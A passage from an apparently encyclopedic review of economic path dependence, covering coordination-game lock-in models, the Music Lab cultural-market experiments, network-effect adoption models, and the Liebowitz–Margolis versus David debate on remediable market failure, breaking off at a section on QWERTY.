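| User has B | 3 | 2 |

If everyone uses A, everyone gets 4, and if everyone uses B, everyone gets 2. Both are conventions, since no one gains by switching alone. But A is riskier, because an A user who meets a B user gets nothing, while the B user gets 3. If a fraction p of possible partners use A, an A user gets 4p on average and a B user gets 3p + 2(1 - p), or 2 + p, so A is better only if p is greater than two thirds. Economists call B risk dominant because it has the higher average payoff when a partner is equally likely to use either technology.

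Suppose that ten people all choose again between A and B in every period. Each takes the option that would pay more given the whole group's choices in the previous period, but has a 5 percent chance of taking the other by mistake. The group switches from A to B if at least four people err in the same period, which happens about once in 970 periods, and from B to A if at least seven do, which happens about once in 12 million periods. The group therefore spends more than 99.9 percent of its time with B, even though B pays everyone half as much as A.

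### Waiting times

By the same calculation, in a group of 100 with the same payoffs and error rate, 34 people have to err at once to overturn A, which takes about 8 × 10^18 periods on average. Even at one period per second, that is longer than the age of the universe. Knowing that a lock-in will eventually end is therefore of little use to people stuck with a convention unless they also have an estimate of how long that will take. The economist Glenn Ellison made this point in 1993, and *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) cites it along with later work on when the wait is shorter.

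The wait is shorter if a large change can happen in small steps. Suppose that the 100 people stand in a ring and deal only with their two neighbours. If two neighbours both choose B by mistake, each of them now has one partner with A and one with B. B pays them 2.5 on average and A pays 2, so they stay with B. The people on either side of them now also have one partner with each, so they switch too, and B spreads around the ring. Two neighbours err together about once every five periods. The ring abandons A within a few dozen periods, while a group in which everyone deals with everyone else would effectively never do so. A does not spread back in the same way, because someone with one A partner and one B partner still does better with B.

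The long-run outcome also depends on how mistakes arise. In 1996 James Bergin and Barton Lipman proved that, with suitably chosen error rates, any convention that is stable without mistakes can become the long-run winner. Suppose that, in the group of ten, dissatisfied B users try A 25 percent of the time, while A users still err 5 percent of the time. The average wait to leave B falls to about 285 periods, against 970 to leave A, so the group now spends about three quarters of its time with A, the better technology. This is a serious objection to using the 1993 results to predict that the less risky convention will prevail, because that prediction requires mistakes to be about equally rare under both conventions, and people have reason to experiment more when they are badly served.

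In these models, lock-in is a matter of degree. Its strength depends on how many people have to move together, whom they deal with and how often they try something else. The models also treat departures as accidents, but a government or a firm can organise many people to leave at once, without waiting for enough accidental departures to coincide.

### Rerunning history in the Music Lab

Urn models are hard to test on real markets because each market has only one history. Suppose that adopters do not influence one another. Each chooses red with a fixed probability that reflects red's appeal, and an observer considers every value of that probability equally likely. Any particular order with k reds out of n then has probability k!(n - k)!/(n + 1)!, exactly as in Pólya's urn. The observer therefore cannot tell from a single sales record whether red won through appeal or through early luck. *Inferring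 cumulative advantage from longitudinal records* (2023) proves more generally that for any model in which talent explains success, there is a path-dependent model that makes the same predictions about success over time, and vice versa.

An experiment can avoid this problem by running the same market several times. Salganik, Dodds and Watts did this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). On their website, Music Lab, 14,341 people, most of them recruited through a website for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. The researchers randomly assigned a fifth of the visitors to an independent group that saw only the names of the bands and songs. They divided the rest among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where visitors also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each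 song. Every song started with zero downloads in each world, so the worlds were eight separate runs of the same market.

The researchers ran two experiments of about 7,000 people each. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, and visitors to the eight worlds had about a 20 percent chance of listening to the most popular song, compared with 7 percent for a song of average popularity. In the second, the page listed the songs from most to least downloaded, and the chance of listening to the top song rose to almost 50 percent.

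Salganik and colleagues used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally downloads were spread across songs. It is 0 if all songs get the same number of downloads and close to 1 if one song gets them all. The coefficient ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 across the worlds in the first experiment and from 0.45 to 0.56 in the second. In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in every world than in the independent group.

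The researchers measured unpredictability as the average gap between a song's market shares in two different worlds. Some gap would arise by chance even if nobody copied anyone, so they repeatedly split the independent group into random halves and measured the gap between those. In both experiments, the gap between worlds was significantly larger than the gap between halves. The gap between worlds was also about 50 percent larger in the second experiment than in the first, but this is weaker evidence because the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p of about 0.06) and the participants differed (36 percent were female in the first experiment and 74 percent in the second).

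Songs fared differently from one world to another, but within limits. The songs that the independent group liked best rarely did badly, and those it liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The best songs had the least predictable market shares, since a favourite could end up with either a modest share or a very large one. A song's average rank across the eight worlds in the first experiment had a correlation of 0.93 with its average rank in the second. The results fit a market in which better songs are more likely to succeed and early listeners strongly affect how well each song does, but they do not show that an inferior song can easily take over.

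### Later experiments

In a follow-up, *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, Salganik and Watts (2009) recruited 2,930 people who were older, more often male and more international than the earlier participants, and placed them in two worlds and one independent group. Downloads were about as unequal as in the second experiment, and the worlds again differed more than chance would explain. But the gap between them was smaller than before, perhaps because these participants listened to 7.2 songs each instead of 3.5, so good songs were less likely to go unnoticed. This suggests that early luck matters less when people try more of the options themselves. With only two worlds, the experiment could not measure unpredictability as well as the earlier ones.

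Tastes also affected how songs ranked. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds of the second experiment, but it came fifth and sixth in the two worlds of the third.

In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts tested whether a false lead could become a real one. They inverted the displayed popularity of songs in a market with 12,207 participants, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity, whether high or low, became real over time, but the inversion did not sustain itself for the market as a whole.

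Other researchers have compared urn models with people's answers to questions. Franchini describes experiments by Arnout van de Rijt in 2019 in which participants chose between two answers to each of seven questions after seeing how many others had chosen each. In one experiment, with 530 people, the counts started from zero. In another, with 3,500 people, option A started with a false lead of about 110 to 10. Franchini uses the pair to show how the starting count affects an urn. The first few choices can send the share along very different paths when the counts start from zero, but when the starting count is already a sizeable part of the total, the later path is largely predictable from the starting share and the function f. Researchers have since estimated f itself from experiments, so they can look for its crossings without waiting for the market to settle.

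The Music Lab is good evidence that copying can make identical markets end differently. It is weaker evidence about technologies such as railways and keyboards. Salganik and colleagues expected influence to be far stronger outside the experiment, where marketing, reviews and product placement add to it. Participants also lost nothing by choosing differently from everyone else, since they could enjoy an unpopular song just as much as a popular one, whereas a railway that chose an unusual gauge lost traffic.

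## Why users of a network technology switch too late or too early

How useful a railway gauge or a file format is depends on what other people choose, including people who choose later. Adopters in Arthur's model consider only past adoptions, but in the mid-1980s economists began to model users who also consider who will adopt later. In these models, users may stay with an old technology even when switching would benefit them as a group (excess inertia), or switch even when this harms the group as a whole, including those left behind (excess momentum).

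### Who moves first

Two firms use an old system. Each can switch to a new one but cannot switch back. A firm's yearly earnings depend on both firms' choices.

| | Other firm stays | Other firm moves |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stays | 5 | 4 |
| Firm moves | 3 | 8 |

In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed that if firms know each other's payoffs and all prefer the new system, they all switch. Suppose two firms each get 8 if both use the new system, 5 if both keep the old one, and 4 if left alone on the old one. Once one firm has switched, the other does too, because 8 is more than 4. The first firm can predict this, so it switches to get 8 rather than 5. The same reasoning applies to any number of firms that decide in turn. The last firm switches if all the others have, the one before it knows this, and so on back to the first.

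The argument breaks down when each firm is unsure what the other wants. Let p be a firm's estimate of the chance that the other will follow. The firm then expects to earn 8p + 3(1 - p) on average by moving first, and it keeps its 5 if nobody moves, so it moves first only if p is above 40 percent. If both firms would follow but each puts the chance at 35 percent, each expects only 4.75 from moving first, so both stay at 5 when they could have had 8.

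In Farrell and Saloner's full model, firms differ in how much they like the new system, and each firm knows only its own preference. Heggedal, Helland and Neset Joslin (2016), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, turned this into an experiment. Each player draws a private number θ between 0 and 10. If both players stay, each gets 7. If only one moves, the mover gets θ and the other gets 5. If both move, each gets their own θ plus 2. Players can move in the first stage, or wait and decide in the second.

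Players with θ below 3 never switch, because even if the other player also switches, the new system gives them less than the 5 they get from staying on the old one alone. In equilibrium, players above 6 lead, and those between 3 and 6 follow if the other has led. A player at exactly 6 is indifferent between leading and waiting. Seventy percent of possible partners would follow, so the expected value of leading is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 = 7.4. Forty percent would lead, so the expected value of waiting is 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 7 = 7.4.

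Two players with θ = 5.9 therefore both wait and get 7 each, although they would get 7.9 each if they moved together. Only 1 percent of random pairs are stuck in this way, but if a lone mover gets θ/2 instead of θ, the cut-off for leading rises to 7.3 and about 5 percent are stuck. The model also produces switches that lower the players' combined payoff. If one player has θ = 6.5 and the other 3.2, the first leads and the second follows, because following gives 5.2 and staying gives 5. Their combined payoff falls from 14 to 13.7.

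The experiment covered 1,913 pairings of students in Oslo, who chose between a circle and a square and never met the same partner twice. Players followed much as the theory predicts. Among those with a middling θ, about nine in ten moved after the other player had led, and more than nine in ten stayed if the other had stayed. Players were less willing to lead, when success depended on guessing what the other player would do. Among players with θ above 7 who stood to gain even from moving alone, 92 percent led. When a lone mover got only half as much, 71 percent of players with a similarly high θ led.

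In one session of 20 students, players could send a non-binding message before the first stage. Pairs who wanted the same system earned 95 percent of the maximum possible, compared with 89 percent for similar pairs without messages. Messages help less when the two players disagree. Only 40 percent of partners who prefer the old system would follow a leader, so when a player learns that the other has this preference, the cut-off for leading rises from 6 to 6.2. Heggedal and colleagues also calculated the effect of subsidies, either a prize for switching together or insurance for a leader whom nobody follows. Each unit spent raised the players' payoffs by less than one unit, and by even less when players made mistakes.

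Users may be less likely to follow others in switching when they are unsure of the new technology's value. Heggedal and colleagues contrast their results with a 2014 experiment by Brindisi, Çelen and Hyndman, in which players were uncertain about the value of the choice rather than about each other's tastes. Those players were much less inclined to do what the other player did.

Firms also wait when they can switch only now and then, such as when a contract expires. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) models these chances as arriving at random. With the earnings in the first table and a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the two firms gain from switching if each gets a chance more than once every 20 years on average. But neither starts if chances come less than once every 15 years, because the first to switch would spend too long alone on the new technology. If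 chances come once every 10 to 15 years, each firm would start if it thought the other never would, but prefers to let the other go first. Farrell and Saloner named this the penguin effect, after penguins that wait for another to test the water for predators.

### The users left behind

The 1986 paper's other model concerns the installed base, the people and equipment already committed to an option. Existing users cannot switch, while new users arrive steadily and can choose either option. Lai's (2009) *Notes on "Installed Base and Compatibility"* sets out a version in which each user's benefit rises linearly with the size of the network, and a numerical example illustrates it.

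An old system has 100 users and gains one a year. With x users, it is worth 100 + x a year to each of them, so it is now worth 200. The table compares it with two possible replacements, P and Q. The table's totals are present values at a discount rate of 10 percent. At that rate, a steady 1 a year is worth 10, and an amount that starts at 0 and grows by 1 each year is worth 100.

| | System P | System Q |
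|---|---|---|
| Yearly value to each user, with x users | 250 + x | 40 + 15x |
| Value to the first newcomer if all later ones follow | 2,600 | 1,900 |
| Value of being the last to join the old system | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Total gain to newcomers if they all switch | 5,000 | 12,000 |
| Total loss to the 100 existing users | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Net effect of the switch | -5,000 | +2,000 |
| What newcomers do | Switch | Stay |

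System P is a case of excess momentum. The first newcomer chooses it even if every later one returns to the old system, because P is then worth 2,500 and the old system 2,100. The existing users keep the benefits they already have, but each loses 100 because their network stops growing. Each newcomer gains 50 a year, worth 500 on arrival, and the newcomers together gain 5,000. That is half of what the existing users lose, but no newcomer has a reason to consider that loss.

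System Q is a case of excess inertia that does not depend on uncertainty. The first newcomer knows that everyone else would follow, but still prefers to be the last to join the old system because Q is worth little until its network grows. Only users who arrive in the first year and a half or so would lose from a general switch to Q, but the switch never starts because they would have to go first.

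The loss in the case of P depends on existing users being stuck for good. If they could all replace their equipment after ten years, their loss up to then would be about 2,640 instead of 10,000, and the switch to P would raise the total benefit. Excess momentum is therefore more plausible for long-lived equipment and skills that are hard to acquire than for short-lived gadgets. In Farrell and Saloner's example, owners of standard 8 mm home movie equipment found it harder to buy supplies after Super 8 arrived.

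Software upgrades can cause a similar loss without stranding anybody permanently. *The neo-Luddite's lament* (Ellison and Fudenberg, 2000) studies upgrades that can read files from the old version but produce files that the old version cannot read. Each person who upgrades thus makes the old version less useful to those who have not. In the paper's model, a monopoly may sell more upgrades than is good for society, and sometimes more than is good for its own profits. It would then earn more by promising not to upgrade, but once it has an improved version it will want to sell it to new customers.

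### Announcements and temporary price cuts

A firm can exploit these effects by announcing a product before it is ready. Farrell and Saloner pointed out that this can do harm, because every customer who waits shrinks the old network and enlarges the new one. Earlier writers had thought it harmless, since the firm stakes its reputation and customers make the final decision. If an announcement of system Q persuades one buyer to wait a year for it, the next buyer can join a network that already has a member. Q is then worth 2,050 to that next buyer, while being the last to join the old system is worth 1,990, so the switch begins.

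That would be good in the case of Q. But an announcement can also launch a system that is not worth having, and later customers who join it cannot undo the loss to the installed base. An announcement costs its maker almost nothing, whereas a price cut with the same effect would cost money on every sale.

Conversely, the owner of an old system can cut its price to keep a newcomer out. Against system P, a discount worth 600 would keep the first new buyer even if that buyer expected everyone else to leave. Each buyer who stays makes the old network more valuable, so the discount can fall by 10 with each buyer and end after 60. The discounts cost about 5,000 in total present value. Afterwards even a rival that could return at no cost would attract few buyers, so a temporary price cut can have a permanent effect.

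Courts would find this hard to judge. A common test for predatory pricing is whether the price is below the firm's average variable cost, and an owner with a large installed base may never need to go that low. The tactic can also raise or lower welfare. Keeping P out would protect existing users from a loss larger than the newcomers' gain, but keeping out a better system would deprive later users of it.

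### Expectations, compatibility and sponsors

Prices and announcements work partly through what buyers expect. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) models buyers who have to guess the size of each network before they buy, and considers only outcomes in which the guesses prove correct. Several outcomes can meet this condition. Imagine 100 buyers and two equally good products, A and B, each worth 20 on its own and a further 30 if everybody uses it. If all the buyers expect A to win, A is worth 50 to them and B only 20. The maker of A can then charge almost 30 more than its rival and still sell to everyone, as the buyers expected. The same would be true of B if they all expected B to win.

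Compatibility removes that advantage. If A and B work together, through a common standard or a gateway that converts between them, both are worth 50 and A's maker can no longer charge extra. Katz and Shapiro concluded that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to resist compatibility even when society would gain from it, while firms with small networks or weak reputations tend to favour it, sometimes even when it costs society more than it is worth.

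*Technology Adoption in the Presence of Network Externalities* (1986) examines the effect of sponsors. An early group of 100 buyers chooses between technologies A and B, followed by a later group of 100. Both technologies cost 10 per unit to make. A is worth 20 to a buyer if only one group uses it and 30 if both do. B is worth 18 and 28, so A is worth 2 more for the same number of users.

If nobody owns either technology, competition brings both prices down to 10. Both groups buy A, and each buyer gains 20 after paying. If a sponsor owns B while A remains open to all, the sponsor can offer B to the early group for just under 8, losing about 2 on each unit. Early buyers who expect the later group to join them gain slightly more than 20 from B, so they choose it. Later buyers would gain only 20 - 10 = 10 by adopting A without the early group, so the sponsor can charge them almost 18 for B and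 make nearly 8 a unit. Both groups buy B although it is worse, and the total benefit falls from 4,000 to 3,600.

No supplier of A can respond in the same way, because rivals would undercut any price high enough to recover the early losses. If A had a sponsor too, that sponsor could earn up to 12 on each later sale, so it could afford a bigger early discount than B's sponsor, and A would win. Katz and Shapiro showed more generally that the technology that is better today has the advantage when neither has a sponsor. They found that if only one has a sponsor, that technology has the advantage, even if it is somewhat inferior. If both have sponsors, the technology that will be better tomorrow has the advantage, since its sponsor has more to earn later. Sponsors can therefore correct the bias towards early leads in Arthur's model, but they can also get the worse technology adopted when only one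 technology has a sponsor.

*An Experimental Market with Network Effects and One Sponsored Seller* (2003) tested this model in a laboratory, with two sellers and two groups of buyers who bought in turn. The buyers behaved much as predicted, but the overall evidence was mixed.

Rival new standards can also delay adoption. In a model by Marc Rysman, firms in a very competitive market back different standards to avoid competing directly, and consumers put off buying either. Removing one standard leads consumers to adopt the other at once.

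Field data support the models' premise that buyers pay more for a larger network. Erik Brynjolfsson and Chris Kemerer estimated in 1996 that a spreadsheet program with a 1 percent larger installed base sold for about 0.75 percent more, and that programs with the menu layout of the market leader, Lotus, sold for 46 percent more on average. These estimates do not show whether buyers would have been better off with a different leader, because nobody observes the prices and quality of a network that did not form.

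### Groups that leave an inferior option and groups that stay

Laboratory experiments can supply the missing comparison, because the experimenter decides which option is better. Hossain and Morgan (2009), in *The Quest for QWERTY*, put 80 participants into groups of four. Each group had two players of each of two types, like two buyers and two sellers choosing between two trading platforms. A player earned more if players of the other type were on the same platform and less if the rival of the same type was there. Each round lasted 15 periods. Only one platform, usually the inferior one, was open for the first five periods, and players chose freely between the two for the last ten.

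According to a summary by Hossain's university, HKUST (2010), every market tipped to a single platform and none tipped to the inferior one. When the superior platform came second and charged a higher access fee, it took four periods to reach 90 percent of the market. When it came first, it lost some users to the newcomer for two periods and then won them back. Hossain and Morgan concluded that lock-in is more a danger in theory than in real markets.

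However, their payoffs made leaving rather easy. In one version, four players earn 7 each after fees if they all use the inferior platform and 9 each if they all use the superior one. A player who switches alone earns 1, but a player who switches with just one player of the other type still earns 7, as does the partner. The two who stay drop to 5, so they have good reason to follow.

Many other coordination games give players no such protection. In 1990 John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil asked groups of 14 to 16 people to pick a number from 1 to 7. Each player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number. Each earned $1.30 if everybody picked 7 and 70 cents if everybody picked 1. By the fourth round the lowest number was 1 in all seven groups, and it stayed there.

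Group size accounts for much of this. Someone who picks 7 while one other person picks 1 earns 10 cents, so 7 is the better choice only if the chance that everyone else also picks 7 is above one half. That requires more than 50 percent confidence in a single partner, but about 95 percent confidence in each of 14 others who decide independently. When Van Huyck and colleagues had people play in fixed pairs, most pairs reached 7.

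Small groups can also fail to settle on the superior platform. Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, repeated Hossain and Morgan's experiment with 108 students in Oslo and got much the same result. They then raised a single payoff from 8 to 19 after fees. A player earns this payoff by staying on the inferior platform after the rival of the same type has left, which gives the player both trading partners. The change gave nobody a reason to leave the superior platform once all four players were there. The table gives the superior platform's average share of choices in the experiment's last ten periods, for the same pair of platforms throughout.

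| | Inferior platform open first | Superior platform open first |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and Morgan's payoffs | 93% | 99% |
| With the raised payoff | 24% | 51% |

The head start made a statistically significant difference in both rows, although each figure comes from only four or five groups. Heggedal and Helland explain the bottom row by simple learning. Players repeated whatever had paid well, and the raised payoff sometimes rewarded them for staying behind. In real markets, a firm that keeps serving an old network after its competitors have left may profit in the same way.

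These groups did not lock in to the inferior platform either. More than a quarter of players changed platform from one period to the next, compared with 4 percent under the original payoffs. In their 2007 survey of the field, Farrell and Klemperer distinguish such splintering from coordination on the wrong option. Splintering wastes network benefits but leaves the outcome open, whereas Van Huyck's groups settled on the worst outcome.

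The economist Tom Bozzo (2009) objected that Hossain and Morgan's design lacks increasing returns in David's sense. Their groups never grew, so an early lead could not build up an installed base, and players chose again every period with no equipment or training to give up. The experiment is good evidence that four people who can all move at once will usually find the better platform. It is much weaker evidence about newcomers who arrive one at a time when earlier users are already committed, as with system Q. Grabicki and Weghake (2016), in *Why the QWERTY phenomenon is not just in the theorists' minds*, add that such studies leave out status quo bias, people's tendency to keep what they have. They give examples of industries with inferior market leaders, but expect the harm to be temporary as long as innovators are free to introduce new business models.

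## When lock-in to an inferior option counts as a market failure

Outside the laboratory, an economist who claims that a market settled on the wrong technology has to explain who could have known this and what they could have done about it. Liebowitz and Margolis based their 1995 critique on these two questions and divided path dependence into three degrees.

### Three degrees of path dependence

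First-degree path dependence has lasting effects but causes no loss. Liebowitz and Margolis give the example of a person who parts their hair on the left one day and does so for life. A factory's choice of power system can also commit the plant to that system for decades, but the owner can allow for this when choosing.

In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time. For example, Spain's railways have a different gauge from France's. According to Puffert, the mismatch has become more costly as Spain's economy has merged with the rest of the European Union's, but an estimated conversion cost of $5 billion has ruled out a change. Liebowitz and Margolis also include cases in which people know of a better arrangement but getting it would cost more than it is worth.

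Third-degree path dependence is a loss that people could have foreseen and avoided. Suppose most buyers of video recorders prefer one format but don't know that the others share their preference, and the rival format wins the market because of a small early lead. The inefficiency is remediable if a feasible arrangement could have coordinated these buyers at a cost below what they stood to gain.

Suppose people choose action a0 at time t0, and an alternative a1 later proves to have had a higher discounted net benefit. The path dependence is second-degree if nobody knew this at t0 and third-degree if the information was available then. Net benefit means the total for everyone, so a change can count as an improvement even if some people lose by it and nobody compensates them.

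The economist Oliver Williamson's test of remediability counts every cost of making a change, including negotiation and administration. If persuading all owners of video recorders to switch would cost more than the switch is worth, Liebowitz and Margolis see no market failure, because they treat these costs like the cost of new machines. They argue that only third-degree path dependence, an inefficient outcome that could have been remedied, contradicts standard economics, which assumes that people act on gains they see. They also argue that nobody had convincingly documented a market sustaining such an error.

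Whether a lock-in counts as remediable depends on the date at which it is judged. Liebowitz and Margolis accept a remedy that is available now or was available in the past, while Langlois (2009), in *QWERTY in the Long Run*, describes third-degree outcomes as regrettable afterwards and remediable beforehand. A mistake may be cheap to correct at first but no longer remediable later, as with Australia's mismatched railway gauges.

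Arthur suggested that electric cars might now be better than petrol cars if manufacturers had developed them since the start of the twentieth century. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that nobody can confirm or refute this without knowing what the battery research that was never done would have found. This is a fair objection, but it applies equally to the claim that petrol cars would have stayed ahead.

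### What a sponsor could earn

Their main argument against the third degree is that anyone who knows of a better option can profit by getting others to adopt it. An avoidable lock-in therefore requires someone who knows enough to choose correctly but passes up the profit.

Liebowitz and Margolis give the example of two towns where each new firm benefits from the firms already there. Whoever owns the land in the better town can offer early arrivals cheap leases and recover the money in rent from later ones. A patent owner can do the same with a technology.

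Arthur's example with identical adopters shows how much money this would take. After n adoptions, A is worth 10 + 0.1n to the next adopter and B is worth 4 + 0.3n. Suppose that 100 people will adopt one or the other, that B has an owner and that A is open to all. B's owner can pay each early adopter enough to match what they would have received if everybody had chosen A. These payments go to the first 30 adopters and total 93. The owner can then charge the other 70 their full gain over the all-A path, a total of 483. The owner keeps 390, the whole gain from choosing B, and no adopter is worse off.

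The owner could spend even less. A is worth only 10 while nobody uses it, so subsidies totalling 63 would be enough to win the first 20 adopters. For the same reason, the owner could charge later adopters all of its technology's value above 10 and earn 885 after subsidies. The adopters would then receive 1,000 in total. Although the market would have picked the better technology, they would be worse off than if all of them had chosen A, which would have given them 1,495.

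Liebowitz and Margolis made a similar comparison, with payoffs rising in steps of ten adopters. They calculated that a landowner could profitably offer 100 entrants at most 1,450 in town A and 2,090 in town B. The second figure is for 110 entrants. The correct figure for 100 is 1,750, which still favours B.

### When the sponsor's plan fails

The plan works only if someone owns the technology, because rivals would otherwise undercut the prices that repay the subsidies, as in Katz and Shapiro's model. An owner who subsidizes early adopters enough to leave them no worse off than on the A path doesn't break even until the 61st adopter. At ten adopters a year, a patent would have to last just over six years.

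The owner also needs credit. At ten adopters a year, the owner pays subsidies for three years and earns most of the profits towards the end of the decade, so the plan loses money if the owner has to borrow at more than about 30 percent a year. At five adopters a year, it loses money above about 14 percent, a rate that a new firm with an unproven product might well have to pay.

The owner also needs some foresight, though it need not be perfect. Suppose that B may fail to improve at all, and that ten people have to adopt it before anyone can tell. If B fails, the owner has lost about 65 on keeping those ten as well off as they would have been on the A path. The attempt is therefore worthwhile if the chance of success is above about one in seven. If it takes 50 adopters to find out, the possible loss rises to about 420, and the chance of success has to be slightly better than even. Private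 sponsors are thus most likely to rescue technologies whose promise becomes clear after only a few people have adopted them.

A rival sponsor can defeat the plan even when everyone knows all the payoffs. Suppose A has an owner as well. As long as nobody uses B, it is worth 4, so A's owner can charge the first buyer up to 6 and the hundredth up to 15.9, or 1,095 in total. B's owner could make at most 885. A's owner can therefore afford to offer the first few buyers more, although B would be worth 390 more overall. In Katz and Shapiro's model with two sponsors, the technology that would be better tomorrow had the advantage, but that technology improved with time, whereas B improves only if people adopt it.

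Liebowitz and Margolis expected the option that creates more wealth to have the advantage in such a contest. This holds if an owner can sign up all 100 buyers at once, because B's owner can then offer them up to 18.85 each on average, while A's owner can offer only 14.95. An owner could make such an offer to a single company ordering 100 machines, but not to separate buyers who arrive over many years.

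### David's replies

David objected that the three degrees classify the wrong thing. In *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* (1997), he argued that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure. A factory that poisons a river is a market failure even if the outcome does not depend on early events. Liebowitz and Margolis count an old machine that stays in use until it wears out as first-degree path dependence, but it does not meet David's definition because its influence does not outlast it.

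David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, went further and called the third degree incoherent. It describes people who know they would gain by moving together, even after paying all the costs of organising the move and compensating the losers. Rational people in that position would already have moved. If the category is empty by definition, the failure to find examples is not evidence of how well markets work. David instead used "lock-in" to mean a stable state that a system cannot leave without an outside shock. Such a state may be the best available, no better or worse than others, or one that everybody regrets.

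The charge of incoherence is strong if the people involved can reach a private agreement at the stated cost, but weaker if a government can act more cheaply than they can. Suppose a switch would bring 100 households a total gain of 300, getting them all to agree would cost 500, and passing a law would cost 100. The households have no reason to organise the switch, so the inferior option persists until the government acts, even though the loss is remediable. Williamson had distinguished private from public remedies in this way, and David complained that Liebowitz and Margolis left the distinction out. With this distinction, the third degree is a coherent category, and whether any real cases belong to it is a question of fact. Puffert considers Britain's small coal wagons a possible case.

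David's second complaint is that if a loss counts only when it exceeds the cost of escape, the cost of escape is ignored, although better early choices might have avoided it. His example is the millennium bug, the risk that software storing years as two digits would fail in 2000. In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999), he put the likely bill at $300 billion. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey thought this small beside what a country such as India could gain from better education and technology. David answered that it was about as much as all foreign direct investment in emerging markets over the previous decade. Neither comparison shows how much of the bill was avoidable, which depends on what longer dates would have cost when programmers first wrote the code.

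McCloskey also asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not switched to a better keyboard if one existed. David considered this argument circular because it assumes that someone would already have profited by correcting any market failure. If a firm finds switching unprofitable today, we can conclude that retraining would cost it more than it would gain, but not how much users would have gained if everyone had learned a different layout from the start.

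Each side put the burden of proof on the other. Liebowitz and Margolis required a specific, feasible alternative before anyone could claim market failure. David asked why sceptics should not have to show that losses are small, since claiming either large or small losses requires a model of a history that never happened. The demand for a feasible alternative is reasonable for someone proposing a government programme, but a historian explaining why a technology prevailed needs less. By David's standard, the historian need only show that several stable paths were open and that whatever selected one gave little weight to long-run consequences.

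Market failure may not have been David's main claim. He wrote in 2000 that he had aimed to bring history into economics and that an obsession with inefficiency had not motivated him. Puffert agrees, and notes that the passage on market failure that critics quote from David's 1985 keyboard article is less than a sentence long. But in that passage David wrote that competition drove the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system", and he blamed decentralised decisions for keeping it there. Liebowitz and Margolis had good reason to read it as a claim of avoidable error, even if the rest of David's theory does not depend on it.

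### What foresight can and cannot repair

Much of the disagreement is about what adopters know. As Puffert points out, Arrow understood Arthur's model to apply where people form their expectations from limited information. In the example with identical adopters, buyers and suppliers may believe that A will always yield higher returns, so nobody expects to profit from sponsoring B. Most of the disputed cases involve this kind of limited foresight, which makes them second-degree path dependence. Puffert considers the remediability test useful for deciding what a government should do, but thinks it leads Liebowitz and Margolis to dismiss large losses because nobody could have prevented them.

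North American railways removed their breaks of gauge once these became expensive, much as Liebowitz and Margolis would predict. But elsewhere, costly differences survived where regional networks had already grown large before the value of a common gauge became clear. Every country or continent that settled on one gauge adopted one of the earliest in use there. Foresight helped builders choose among the gauges they had inherited, but it did not help them return to the best one.

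Foresight among rival firms does not remove path dependence either. Each firm may plan well and still be unable to control what the others do, so early events can decide which one collects the profits. Puffert notes that the three degrees of path dependence do not cover who wins and who loses.

### Policy when nobody knows which option is better

If regulators know no more than adopters, the possibility of lock-in gives them no basis for choosing which technology to support. The thesis *Backing the Wrong Horse* models a central authority that chooses one technology in each period and learns about it from use. The authority does better on average than a free market, but even with complete control it cannot rule out an inferior technology taking over.

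Arthur's example shows why. Suppose an authority decides for all 100 adopters and thinks B has a one-in-five chance of improving. Otherwise B will stay at 4, and it takes ten adopters to find out. If the trial succeeds, the total rises by 390. If it fails, ten people receive only 4 each and A's improvement starts ten adopters late, so the total falls by about 155. The trial loses about 46 on average, so the authority is right to choose A. In one such case out of five, B would have improved, and the market ends up with the worse technology although nobody has made a mistake.

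The trial is worthwhile for the authority only if B's chance is above 28 percent. A private sponsor would run it at a chance of one in seven, because the sponsor does not bear the loss from delaying A. Sponsors may therefore experiment too much as well as too little.

A study can be worth paying for even when a trial is not. If a study could reveal B's prospects before anyone adopted, the authority would choose B in the one case out of five in which it is better and gain 78 on average. At any price below 78, the study would be worth commissioning and would also satisfy Liebowitz and Margolis's test, since its benefit would exceed its full cost.

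David proposed that governments should try to keep options open for longer than impatient buyers and sellers would like, and improve the information on which everybody chooses. He did not want the state to pick winners, as critics assumed anyone who believed in path dependence would. He asked when a government should act as much as whether it should, because a commitment that is hard to reverse is worth postponing only while useful information is still arriving. Delay harms the people who go without the technology in the meantime, and David accepted that at some point this harm outweighs the value of further information.

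Arthur's model shows a limitation of delay. If a technology's merits become clear only through use, a government that holds back every option learns nothing. To learn, it would have to keep several in limited use at once, which slows the improvement of each. Simulations in *Backing the Wrong Horse* suggest that stronger learning effects lead to earlier lock-in and make lock-in to an inferior technology more likely. Governments therefore have the least time to discover an early mistake where one is most likely.

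## The dispute over the QWERTY keyboard

Economists have argued more about QWERTY, the typewriter keyboard layout named after the first six letters of its top row, than about any other supposed case of lock-in. They dispute whether it won by accident, whether it is slower than its rivals, whether switching would be worth the cost, and whether its survival is a market failure. A person can consistently answer yes to some of these questions and no to others.

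### David's account

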